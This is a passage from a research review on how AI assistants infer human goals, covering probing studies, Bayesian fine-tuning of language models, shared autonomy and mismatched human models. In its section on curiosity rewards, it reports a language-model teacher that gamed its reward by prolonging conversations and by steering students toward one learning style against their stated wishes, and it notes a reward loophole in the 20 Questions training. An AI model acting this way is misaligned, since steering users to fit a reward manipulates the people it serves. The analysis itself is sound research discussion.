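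Only one of the 6.67 bits concerns the treasure. The 102 equally likely states combine 51 positions with two treasure locations, so position accounts for the other 5.67 bits. A network could therefore pass the 5-bit mark without encoding the treasure's location. The high return rules that out here, but a study of assistants would need to measure information about the goal separately from other information.

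Lambrechts and colleagues also added random variables that were irrelevant to the task. During training, the networks' memory came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. With four irrelevant variables, however, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because they contained more information in total, and a probe could have read both kinds.

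*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that predicted rewards but took no actions. The tasks copied experiments in which mice smell an odour and then receive a drink after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In the second task, the drink never came in 10% of trials, so a long wait was evidence that none was coming. The exact belief covered 25 possible states, while the network learned only to predict future reward, a single number.

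| Variation in the exact belief that a linear readout explained | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drink on every trial | 38% | 61% |
| Drink missing on 10% of trials | 41% | 67% |

These are averages over 12 networks with 50 units each. Training clearly helped, but networks with random weights already reached about three fifths of the final score. Larger untrained networks gave still better readouts.

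A test of how the memory changed over time separated trained from untrained networks more reliably. An exact belief takes up to 14 time steps to settle after an odour and 10 after a drink. The memory also took longer to settle after an odour than after a drink in every trained network, but not in the untrained networks.

Networks with only two units predicted the reward accurately, but their memories explained much less of the belief. This is an example of the merging that theory allows.

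### Reading where other agents are going

The hidden quantities so far belonged to the environment, but Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for information about other agents. In their game, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each sees its own position and velocity and where the landmarks and the other agents are. After training the agents, the researchers used a linear probe on one agent's hidden layers to predict which landmark each of the others would end up at.

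The linear probe was right 50–70% of the time on the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It did worse on the second layer and on the raw observations, and no better than chance on the agent's actions. The network had made the information in the observations easier for the probe to decode, but it can't have added any, because the observations completely determine the hidden layers.

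The 33% baseline may be too low, however. When the agents spread out correctly, an agent that knows only its own destination can rule out that landmark for the others. Guessing between the remaining two would be right half the time. Some of the probe's success could therefore come from the agent's own plan, which the probe read more accurately than the plans of others. Matiisen and colleagues' comparisons don't separate this effect from information about the other agents' goals.

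The networks had no memory either, so they couldn't build up evidence about a partner over several steps, as an assistant must. The partners had no hidden goal assigned in advance, and "intention" here means where an agent finished.

With the standard training method, probes scored very well because the agents had settled into fixed roles. In one training run, the third agent went to the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without using the network's activations. To get a meaningful test, Matiisen and colleagues used a version of the method that prevented fixed roles by shuffling the order of the agents in every episode.

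The fixed roles also made the agents bad at working with unfamiliar partners. Matiisen and colleagues put each agent with two partners that always went straight to the same landmarks, leaving one free. The agent completed the task in 78% of episodes when its usual landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when either of the other two was free. Agents that had trained together succeeded in 48% of episodes. Shuffling the agents during training made success about equally likely with trained and unfamiliar partners. Training with an ensemble of partners improved teamwork among the trained agents, but they still did worse with unfamiliar partners.

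Networks can also learn about goals by predicting behaviour. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without goal labels. Linear probes for the current subgoal scored about 30% in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onward. The scores declined when the transformer was trained for more than 100,000 steps, so better action prediction doesn't always make a goal easier to decode.

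### Partners' speeds in Overcooked

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studies the agents closest to the end-to-end assistant. These recurrent agents learned through PPO to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn rewards for delivering soup. Each agent had a memory of 128 numbers, and its training included no loss for predicting anything about its partner.

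Each partner had a hidden speed for each of two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A partner might act at every time step when serving but only at every ninth step when preparing. The agent could tell the partner which subtask to work on at any moment, so knowing the speeds was useful. At test time, its partners had combinations of speeds it hadn't seen in training.

Across five kitchen layouts, the recurrent agent delivered more soup than an agent without memory and more than a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It also gave partners more time on the subtask they were faster at. When Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one who had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the agent moved the new partner to the other subtask. Its memory states also came to resemble those from episodes with the new kind of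 partner. This is good behavioural evidence that the agent inferred something about its partner and could revise that inference.

The probes estimated each partner's speed at one subtask from the average of the agent's memory states up to a given time. At the start of an episode they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign them work, and much lower for agents that had trained with equally varied partners but couldn't assign work.

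Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents model their partners when doing so affects what the agents should do. Evidence from training supports this, because the agent settled on a policy that ignored its partners' abilities when it was faster than they needed it to be.

But the agents that couldn't assign work also scored lower than the agents trained with a single partner. An agent trained with one partner has no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet a probe could decode the speeds of new partners from its memory fairly well. A partner's speed affects how the kitchen looks from moment to moment, and this evidently leaves a trace in the agent's memory whether or not the agent needs it. This may partly explain the high accuracy in the main agents.

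The comparison is also weak because the agents had different opportunities to observe their partners. Agents that could assign work could switch a partner between subtasks and see both speeds early. The other agents' partners always switched halfway through the episode, so evidence about the second subtask arrived late, and averaging the memory over the whole episode would have diluted it further. Their lower accuracy could reflect less evidence as well as less need for it.

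The controls were also fairly weak. Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, and Mon-Williams and colleagues report no probes of untrained networks or of the raw observations. The same 46 partners also appeared in both the probes' training and test sets, so a probe could have learned to identify individual partners and output their speeds. A control task that gave each partner a random speed label would show how much this contributed to the results.

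In a final experiment, the agents were "blind". They could sense only their own position and direction and what they were holding, and they never saw the partner. Partners differed in how often they acted at random instead of preparing ingredients competently. Agents tested with six new partners delivered these average numbers of soups per episode:

| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
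| Recurrent, trained with a single partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that even blind agents develop internal models of their partners. The scores show that memory and varied training help a great deal, but agents could achieve them without a partner model. Varied training could also produce a robust routine that works reasonably well with anyone, and memory would help a blind agent keep track of its own work in the kitchen. Probing the agents' memories could help distinguish these explanations.

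All of these traits are abilities. Every partner wants to deliver soup, and the agent knows this from the start. In an assistance game, a partner's ability would be part of the human model, while the goal $\theta$ determines which outcomes earn reward. Misjudging a cook's speed delays the soup, which still earns reward, but misjudging a goal can make the assistant's work harmful. The Overcooked results show that recurrent PPO can learn to track a hidden fact about a partner without labels, but not that it would do so when acting on early guesses is risky, as it is in Minecraft.

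### What a probe of an assistant could settle

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have trained probes to read a human's goal from an end-to-end assistant's memory, or to have changed such a memory to see whether the assistant then helps with a different goal. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't intervene on their agents' memories, but they suggest that future work could start an agent with the memory from an earlier game with the same partner and see whether it adapts faster.

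Woodward and colleagues' object-collecting game would be a good first test, because its recurrent assistants learned to help and there are only two possible targets. An experimenter could record an assistant's memory after the principal has revealed the target, shift it along the direction that a probe associates with the other target, and watch which objects the assistant collects. The test should use several arrangements of objects. If the assistant switched to the other kind of object in all of them, its memory would hold a usable representation of the goal. If it switched in only one, the shift might just have changed a planned route.

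In Minecraft, probes could help show whether recurrent PPO failed to infer the goal or failed to act on it. An experimenter could train one probe on the PPO assistant's memory and another on the visible grid to predict blocks that the human hasn't placed yet. If the memory probe predicted these blocks clearly better than the grid probe, and better than a probe trained on an untrained network's memory, then PPO had learned something about the house and failed mainly to turn it into useful actions. Otherwise, PPO had not learned to infer the goal, and training on goal labels would be the more natural remedy.

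The same test on AssistanceZero would also need an intervention. A successful probe would be unsurprising, because the goal output already predicts the house from layers it shares with the policy, and it would not show whether the policy relies on that information when search is turned off. Pushing the shared layers toward "stone" for one wall and checking whether the assistant starts placing stone there would test this directly.

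## Language-model assistants trained to update beliefs about users

Like the Minecraft assistant, a chatbot that helps someone plan a trip has to work out what the person wants. The language model behind it is a neural network trained first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then to follow instructions. Its weights don't change during a conversation, so it can learn about a new user only from the conversation so far.

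In theory, a language model might not need special training to update its beliefs about a user. The argument that prediction training leads to Bayesian behaviour applies to text as well as to coin tosses, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* uses it to explain how language models pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. But real models only partly follow the theory. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that their predictions change with the order of the examples, which shouldn't affect a Bayesian predictor.

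### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested preference inference in a task small enough to solve exactly. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and a simulated user then reveals their preference. Each flight $o$ has four features $\phi(o)$: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's goal $\theta$ gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the user picks the flight with the highest reward, $\theta \cdot \phi(o)$. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero, there are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users.

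The reference solution, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probabilities for all 624. After seeing the user choose flight $o^*$, it rules out everyone who would have chosen differently:

$$b_{i+1}(\theta) \propto b_i(\theta) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a user with goal } \theta \text{ would choose } o^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The assistant then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best under the averaged weights. The user reveals their choice whatever the assistant recommends, so the assistant can't learn more by recommending a different flight. The task therefore tests inference, but not the decision whether to ask a question.

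After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would score 33%. The Bayesian Assistant scored 58% after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models improved little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Prompting Gemma to reason step by step made little difference, as did giving it 30 rounds instead of five. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

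### Imitating a guesser or an oracle

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models to imitate an assistant in 6,240 conversations, ten for each possible user. In one version, the models imitated an oracle that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, they imitated the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, especially in early rounds. Gemma's accuracy shows the difference:

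| Gemma 2 9B | Flights, round 1 (%) | Flights, round 5 (%) | Hotels, round 5 (%) | Web shopping, round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Imitating the oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Imitating the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |

The training methods ranked in the same order on every task for the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. None of these models had trained on hotels or shopping. The hotel task is the flight task with different features, so web shopping is a more convincing test of transfer. It uses real product descriptions and goals such as "machine washable", for which nobody has an exact Bayesian solution. The advantage of Bayesian teaching was smaller there, only three points for Qwen. A Gemma model trained directly on shopping reached 84%.

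Even so, models trained only on correct answers learned to improve from round to round, so a model can learn some belief updating without being trained for it directly.

### Why wrong guesses can teach more

With enough data, imitating the oracle should work, as log-loss training on goal labels does. The usual drawback of imitating an expert who knows the goal is that the model learns Thompson sampling. That doesn't explain the gap either, because Qiu and colleagues always took each model's most likely answer.

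Noise is a more plausible explanation. Suppose the user would choose the three flights with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, given the conversation so far. The oracle names the first flight in only half of such conversations, and the model would need about 76 of them for the first flight's lead over the second to reach two standard errors. The Bayesian Assistant always gives the same recommendation for the same evidence, so a single example shows what to recommend. That recommendation may be wrong, but it never depends on information the model lacks.

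A control experiment fits this account. Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. The resulting model reached only 45%, so mistakes don't help in themselves. In the example, this noise would change the probabilities to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and the model would need almost six times as many conversations to identify the best flight. They also found that the prior didn't have to be correct, since Gemma still reached 66% after training on a Bayesian Assistant whose prior was the opposite of Gemma's own.

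Noise may not be the whole explanation, though. Qiu and colleagues report that more training examples brought no significant improvement. This would count against the noise explanation if the examples came from the oracle, but they don't specify which teacher they used. The conversations also differed in whether the user corrected the assistant. An oracle is never wrong, so its conversations contain no corrections, whereas the deployed model makes mistakes and has to learn from corrections. The random-error control included corrections, but it also trained the model to make random errors. A cleaner test would keep the Bayesian Assistant's conversations, including the mistakes and corrections, and train the model to give the right answer at each point.

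### Holding a belief and using it

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. This makes it possible to compare what a model can report about the user with what it recommends:

| Gemma 2 9B, round 5 | Its own recommendations (%) | Recommendations calculated from its ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
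| Before fine-tuning | 37 | 48 |
| Before fine-tuning, with the Bayesian Assistant's belief in the prompt | 38 | 62 |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 76 | 72 |
| Trained on its estimates of the user's preferences | 55 | 79 |
| Trained on both | 78 | 79 |

After Gemma was trained to report users' preferences, its reports nearly matched the Bayesian Assistant's 81%, but its recommendations were much less accurate. This resembles the Minecraft result, in which PPO still performed poorly with a goal-prediction output. Supplying the belief as an input didn't help either, at least for a model that hadn't been trained to use one. Qiu and colleagues caution that their wording of the belief may not have been optimal.

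Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained linear probes to recover the Bayesian Assistant's belief from the internal states of the same fine-tuned Gemma models. After four rounds, the KL divergence between the decoded belief and the correct one had fallen to 0.25 in the Bayes-taught model and 0.40 in the oracle-taught one. The original model showed no such signal.

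The researchers then changed the model's belief about the user. For each feature, they averaged the model's internal states over 500 conversations with users who clearly liked high values, and separately over 500 with users who clearly liked low values. They blended these averages into the model's states, across eight layers and about 30 words or word fragments, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would have. The Bayes-taught model scored 0.77 on this test, where chance is about 0.5, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses its belief to choose what to recommend.

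The oracle-taught model scored only 0.52, which Tsvilodub and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't use its encoded beliefs. That conclusion seems too strong. The model's recommendations improve over the rounds, so it must be using some information about the user, perhaps in a form that this intervention missed. A second test suggests that it stores more information about the user than it uses. When they decoded each model's belief and calculated the best flight from it, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by 0.09 for the oracle-taught model, to 0.78, but by only 0.02 for the Bayes-taught model, to 0.86.

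### Rewarding a better estimate of the user

Imitation needs a teacher, and there is rarely an exact Bayesian assistant for open-ended conversation. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their model plays a teacher whose simulated student prefers one of two learning styles. After every exchange, a separate language model with fixed weights reads the conversation and estimates the probability $p_t(u^*)$ of the student's true style $u^*$. The teacher's reward at each turn is

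$$r_t = R_t + \lambda\,\big[p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)\big],$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, which comes at the end of the conversation, and $\lambda$ was 9. Other versions used the rise in the logarithm of the probability, or the probability itself at every turn. The baseline trained on $R_t$ alone. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the conversations in pairs:

| Added reward | Wins against the baseline on personalization (%) | Wins against the baseline on conversation quality (%) |
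|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 75.25 | 40.25 |
| Rise in log probability | 74 | 57.5 |
| Probability at every turn | 63 | 40.5 |

The added reward taught the model to ask about the student's style in the first turn, which the baseline didn't learn to do. But the baseline had no incentive to learn it, because its reward model, unlike the reward in an assistance game, didn't take the student's style into account. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find out about its user when it is rewarded for doing so. It doesn't show that a reward for good help would have failed to teach this.

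Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem applies only if the extra reward cancels out over an episode, but here it adds up to $\lambda\,[p_T(u^*) - p_0(u^*)]$, where $T$ is the end of the conversation. If the classifier starts at 0.5, a conversation that fully reveals the student's style earns up to 4.5 extra points, so the added reward changes the objective as well as helping the assistant learn.

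How the designer measures the improvement also matters. The model that received the probability as a reward at every turn learned to prolong conversations, because each extra turn added more reward. A reward for making the classifier more certain, whether or not it was right, led the teacher to push students toward one style. In one conversation, the student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. An assistant can reduce uncertainty about a person by steering what they say, so the reward has to depend on the true goal.

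### Rewarding changes in the model's own belief

The belief can also come from the model being trained. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small Qwen3 models to play 20 Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each answer, the training program measures the probability $b_t$ that the model itself gives to the secret word $y$. The reward for each turn is

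$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max\!\big(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\, 0\big) + r_p,$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ depends on whether the model finds the word, and $r_p$ is a penalty for long games, repeated questions and badly formatted answers. The best weight was $\lambda = 0.1$, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above. If a question doubles the probability of the right word, it earns about 0.07.

The main baseline, StarPO, rewarded the outcome and gave every turn in a game the same credit. It also had a penalty for long games. These are the shares of games that each model won on words it hadn't trained on:

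| Training | 1.7 billion parameters (%) | 4 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting point for both methods below) | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Outcome reward | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| Outcome reward and belief-change reward | 24.8 | 33.7 |

Outcome reward alone produced roughly half of the total improvement, so it taught the models to ask better questions. The belief-change reward gave them earlier feedback on which questions had helped, which addresses the difficulty PPO had with noisy returns in Minecraft. The larger model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which won 14.4% of its games and is far bigger but did not have this training.

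The reward counts rises in the belief but not falls, so a model that halves the probability of the right word and then restores it earns 0.07 for no progress. Auzina and colleagues found that counting the falls made training less stable. The penalty for repeated questions probably makes this loophole harder to exploit.

A secret word is a simpler target than a preference because it has one correct answer, which the other player knows. Still, the skill carried over to some extent. On a test where the model questions a simulated user and then gives a personalized answer, the belief-trained models scored up to 15% higher than the alternatives. On a customer-service task, the 4-billion-parameter model beat its outcome-trained counterpart by 11 percentage points. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference answer may be a poor target for subjective tasks.

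Both belief-based rewards need the true answer during training, but the answer affects only the reward, so the trained models are still end-to-end policies.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) removes the need for a known answer. It groups the final answers from different attempts by meaning, then rewards each turn for making its own attempt's final answer more likely, with more weight on answers it estimates to be reliable. For an assistant, this could bring back the steering problem, because the model would be rewarded for settling on a mistaken view of the user if the reliability estimate were wrong.

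### Tests of newer models

The training experiments all used small models, so they can't show whether large current models have the same weakness. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b as shopping assistants. All five did well at finding the right product when they received the user's full preferences at the start, but did worse when they had to learn the preferences through conversation, even in a version where clarifying questions could have revealed every preference. They did worse still when some preferences were harder for the simulated user to form.

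These models' main weakness was finding out what the user wanted, rather than acting on it. Part of the loss occurred because users sometimes hadn't yet formed a preference to report, so the scores don't measure inference alone. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both appear in *HorizonBench* (2026), which covers simulated users over six months and an average of 142 to 168 conversations each. In 59% of its questions, a life event has changed the user's preference. In one check, each model read a single answer option without any history and had to name the preference it expressed. GPT-6 Astra was right for 81.6% of 5,000 options and Gemini 4 Argon for 82.0%. This check measures how well the models understand an option, not how well they infer a preference from months of conversation. The errors also mean that some wrong answers on the benchmark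 could come from unclear options rather than a failure to track the user.

### Where the parallel with recurrent policies breaks

A recurrent assistant trained from scratch learns about people only from its simulated humans, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from text about what people tend to want. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the simulated users to preferences that real people had reported, the original Gemma scored around 60% instead of 37%, because most people want cheap flights. It was still not learning about the individual. Its accuracy fell for users whose preferences were further from those it assumed by default, while the Bayes-taught version's accuracy did not. A test with typical users can therefore overstate how well a model infers individual preferences, because guessing the average is often correct. Improvement from round to round is a better measure,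 especially for people with uncommon tastes.

People also tell a chatbot much of what they want. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) distinguishes four ways of expressing a preference: stating it directly, mentioning it in passing, showing it through style, and giving feedback on an experience. A Minecraft player's actions resemble only the last two. A chatbot can learn from a one-sentence direct request what an action-based assistant would need many observations to infer. The remaining problem is to remember the request and apply it.

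These language models also handle evidence differently from recurrent policies, because they are transformers and don't depend on a running memory. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation the Bayes-taught model could use. Its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when it could only gather all the evidence at once, and to 0.56 when it could only pass a running belief from round to round. Both restrictions disrupted the model's normal method, but the larger drop in the second case suggests that it relies less on a running belief than on gathering the evidence at once.

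Finally, an assistance game assumes that the person knows the goal from the start and that it stays fixed. But the shoppers in *Beyond expert users* form some of their preferences during the conversation, and the users in *HorizonBench* change theirs over months. A belief about a fixed $\theta$ would gradually rule out preferences that such a person may adopt later. The assistant would need a model of how goals change, including how its own questions and suggestions affect what the person comes to want.

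## Tests with people and the effect of a wrong human model

Simulated users follow rules that a designer wrote or a network learned, and an assistant trained with them can depend on those rules. Real people adapt to the assistant, change strategy partway through, and sometimes dislike help that saves them time. Most tests of goal inference with people come from shared control (or shared autonomy), in which a person steers a robot or a cursor while a program corrects or completes the steering. The person's commands move the robot or cursor and also give evidence about the goal.

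### Helping toward several goals at once

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a robot arm that keeps an explicit belief over the objects a person might want to grasp. The belief comes from Bayes' rule, with a human model in which a sequence of commands becomes exponentially less likely as its cost for a given goal rises. The robot then looks for the action with the lowest expected cost under the whole belief:

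$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u).$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the person's command and $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ and then completing goal $g$. Like Lazarski and Fisac's robot, this robot plans as if all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the current step, so it never acts to gain information. It infers the goal only from the person's commands, so it can't mistake its own movement for evidence of the goal.

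Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They did this once with the full-belief system and once with a standard alternative, which finds the most likely goal and blends the person's commands with motion toward it. Both systems used the same goal predictor. The full-belief system was significantly faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (p = 0.021). It can help before the goal is clear, because if all three objects lie ahead, moving forward is useful for reaching any of them.

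Part of the difference may simply come from timing. The blending system gave no help until the arm was close to an object, while the full-belief system helped from the start. A fairer comparison would have both start helping at the same time.

The participants still leaned toward blending. They averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the full-belief system), though with ten people this was not statistically significant. They felt more in control with blending, and one disliked feeling that the full-belief arm had a mind of its own.

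Some people who liked the full-belief system began letting the robot do most of the steering and gave only enough input to correct it. The human model assumes that people steer as if they had no help, so it can be wrong about someone who has learned to rely on the robot. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest treating the interaction as a game between the person and the robot.

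### Giving the policy the person's raw commands

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) takes the end-to-end approach. In its main test, a person plays Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft at a marked site. The assistant, or copilot, receives the state of the craft and the person's current command, but not the location of the site. It learns the value of each action by Q-learning, with reward as its only supervision. It discards actions whose value is too far below the best action's and carries out the remaining action closest to the command. A tolerance setting determines how much the copilot overrides the person.

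Twelve people each played 30 episodes alone and 30 with the copilot. With the copilot, each person landed at the site significantly more often and crashed significantly less. The human-copilot pairs also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, although they crashed more. In a smaller test, four people had to land a real quadrotor with its camera pointing at one of four objects. The copilot was given the position of the landing pad but not the choice of object, and people again did better with its help.

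This is good evidence that an end-to-end assistant can help real people without a goal label or a list of goals. It is weaker evidence about recurrent policies, because the copilot had no memory. Reddy and colleagues note that a recurrent policy could in principle use past commands, but they found a memoryless one more effective. That is plausible in a task where the person keeps steering toward the goal, because almost every command gives fresh information about it.

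Reddy and colleagues also compared three inputs to the copilot, but only with a simulated pilot that flew optimally except that it repeated its previous action 85% of the time. The copilot received the current command, a goal estimated by Bayes' rule, or a goal predicted by a separately trained LSTM. Both goal estimates worked better than the current command, and the Bayesian one worked best, though the benefit depended on the tolerance setting. They recommend Bayesian inference when an approximately correct human model is available, and a learned predictor when only the set of goals is known.

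However, the goal estimates used the whole sequence of commands, while the raw-command policy used only the latest one. When a pilot keeps repeating old actions, the latest command is often out of date. Some of the advantage may therefore come from memory rather than from an explicit goal. Testing a recurrent copilot that receives the same sequence of commands would separate the two effects.

### Training the belief and the assistance together

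BRACE, a system from Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, blends the person's command $h$ with an expert policy's action $w$:

$$a = (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\, w.$$

A network sets the level of assistance, $\gamma$, from the state, the full belief over goals and features of the surroundings such as nearby obstacles. PPO trains this network, and the reward also adjusts the module that infers the goal. Humplik and colleagues deliberately prevented the reward from adjusting their inference module. Before this training, the designers fitted the module that infers the goal to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals.

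Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target. They tried five kinds of assistance, for a total of 4,320 trials:

| Assistance | Success (%) | Time (s) | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 8.44 | 0.43 |
| Level set by the user | 86.8 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| Reddy and colleagues' end-to-end method | 89.8 | 5.62 | 0.75 |
| IDA, which steps in only when it rates an expert's action higher | 92.5 | 5.07 | 0.63 |
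| BRACE | 98.3 | 3.30 | 0.89 |

Of the studies with people, this one comes closest to comparing an explicit belief with an end-to-end policy, and the method with the explicit belief did clearly better. But BRACE also had an expert policy, which Reddy and colleagues' end-to-end method lacks, and it showed users which goal it had inferred. The end-to-end method also has no memory, so we can't tell from this result how a good recurrent policy would have done.

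The ablations isolate the effect of the belief better, though Farhadi and colleagues don't report running them with people. Replacing the belief with equal probabilities for all goals raised completion time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds and lowered success by 7.4%. Freezing the pretrained inference module gave 81.5% success, compared with 94.9% when joint training continued from the same starting point.

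That second result seems to be evidence against blocking the reward signal, but it is odd that the version with a frozen belief took 4.13 seconds, longer than the version with no useful belief. A policy can learn to ignore an unhelpful input, so an accurate belief shouldn't make it slower than having no useful belief. Either the ablations used different settings or the frozen version trained poorly.

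Farhadi and colleagues also present a theorem about the advantage of using the full belief. Its central quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim b}\big[U_g(\gamma_g^\star) - U_g(\gamma^\star)\big],$$

where $U_g$ is the utility when the goal is $g$, $\gamma_g^\star$ is the best level of assistance for that goal, and $\gamma^\star$ is the best level under the belief. This compares BRACE's ideal choice with that of an assistant that knows the goal. It therefore measures the cost of uncertainty, and not the advantage over an assistant that follows the most likely goal. The advantage follows more simply from the definition of $\gamma^\star$: no other level has a higher expected utility under the belief. Like every argument of this kind, it assumes that the belief is right.

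### AssistanceZero with human players

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, each of whom built one house from the test set five times. The first build was practice. Participants then built the house once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an assistant trained by imitation, and an experienced Minecraft player. The order of these four builds varied between participants to balance the effect of practice, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

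Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 out of 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90% margins). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed them.

So the gains in simulation carried over to people, at least for houses similar to those in training. But the study had no PPO condition, so it doesn't compare an explicit goal belief with an end-to-end policy. The imitation-trained assistant is a poor substitute for that condition because it learned from different data and was never trained on reward.

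### False confidence from a wrong human model

In the two-goal example, the assistant assumes that a person steps toward A with probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.3 if it is B. Suppose a real person is equally likely to step toward A or away from it whatever their goal, so their steps carry no information about the goal.

After two steps toward A, the assistant's belief in A is 0.88 and it expects to gain 0.51 by helping. The correct belief is still 0.5, so the actual expected reward is

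$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-3) = -1.$$

Two steps toward A occur in a quarter of episodes, and two steps away, which produce a belief of 0.92 in B, occur in another quarter. So after two uninformative steps, the assistant is at least 88% confident in one of the goals half the time. If it has to decide then, it predicts an average gain of 0.185 per episode but actually loses an average of 0.25.

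More observation can make the error worse. Suppose the person steps toward A 70% of the time whatever the goal is, perhaps because the floor is clearer on that side. On average, each step then adds about 0.31 to the log-odds of A. After 20 steps, a typical estimate of the probability of A is about 0.998, when the correct value is still 0.5.

A recurrent policy trained on the same simulated human learns the same mistake. In its training episodes, A is the goal 88% of the time after two steps toward A, and helping earns 0.51 on average. The better PPO optimizes the policy, the more reliably it will help at that point. The problem would not show up in its training return. A learned goal predictor would fail in the same way, because its labels come from the same simulation.

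Either design can leave room for doubt about the human model. Suppose the designer gives a probability of one half to the possibility that the person's steps are uninformative. After two steps toward A, the belief is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times (0.64 + 0.09) + 0.5 \times (0.25 + 0.25)} \approx 0.72,$$

which is below the 0.75 needed for helping. In an explicit model, this takes an extra hypothesis. For a recurrent policy, it means making half of the simulated people behave this way during training.

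Reddy and colleagues trained copilots with one kind of simulated pilot and tested them with others, showing how much a mismatch can hurt the performance of an end-to-end policy. The "signalling" pilot fires the side thrusters toward the landing site and leaves the rest of the flying to the copilot. The "slow" pilot repeats old actions, and the "noisy" pilot sometimes takes a wrong action.

| Copilot trained with | Success with signalling pilot (%) | Success with slow pilot (%) | Success with noisy pilot (%) |
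|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling pilot | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Slow pilot | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Noisy pilot | 10 | 38 | 21 |
| No pilot | 2 | 29 | 4 |

The copilot trained with the slow pilot never landed successfully with the signalling pilot. It had probably learned to treat commands as flying instructions, but the signalling pilot used them to point at the landing site. Swapping the slow and noisy pilots made little difference, though each score comes from only 100 episodes. So a human model can be wrong in many details without doing much harm, as long as it is right about how actions relate to goals.

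Laidlaw and colleagues found something similar in Minecraft. They built eight human models and measured each one's average log loss on real players' actions, where lower is better. A model trained with PPO to build houses efficiently scored 12.2. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would do better, scoring about 9.9. The best model trained by imitation scored 1.9.

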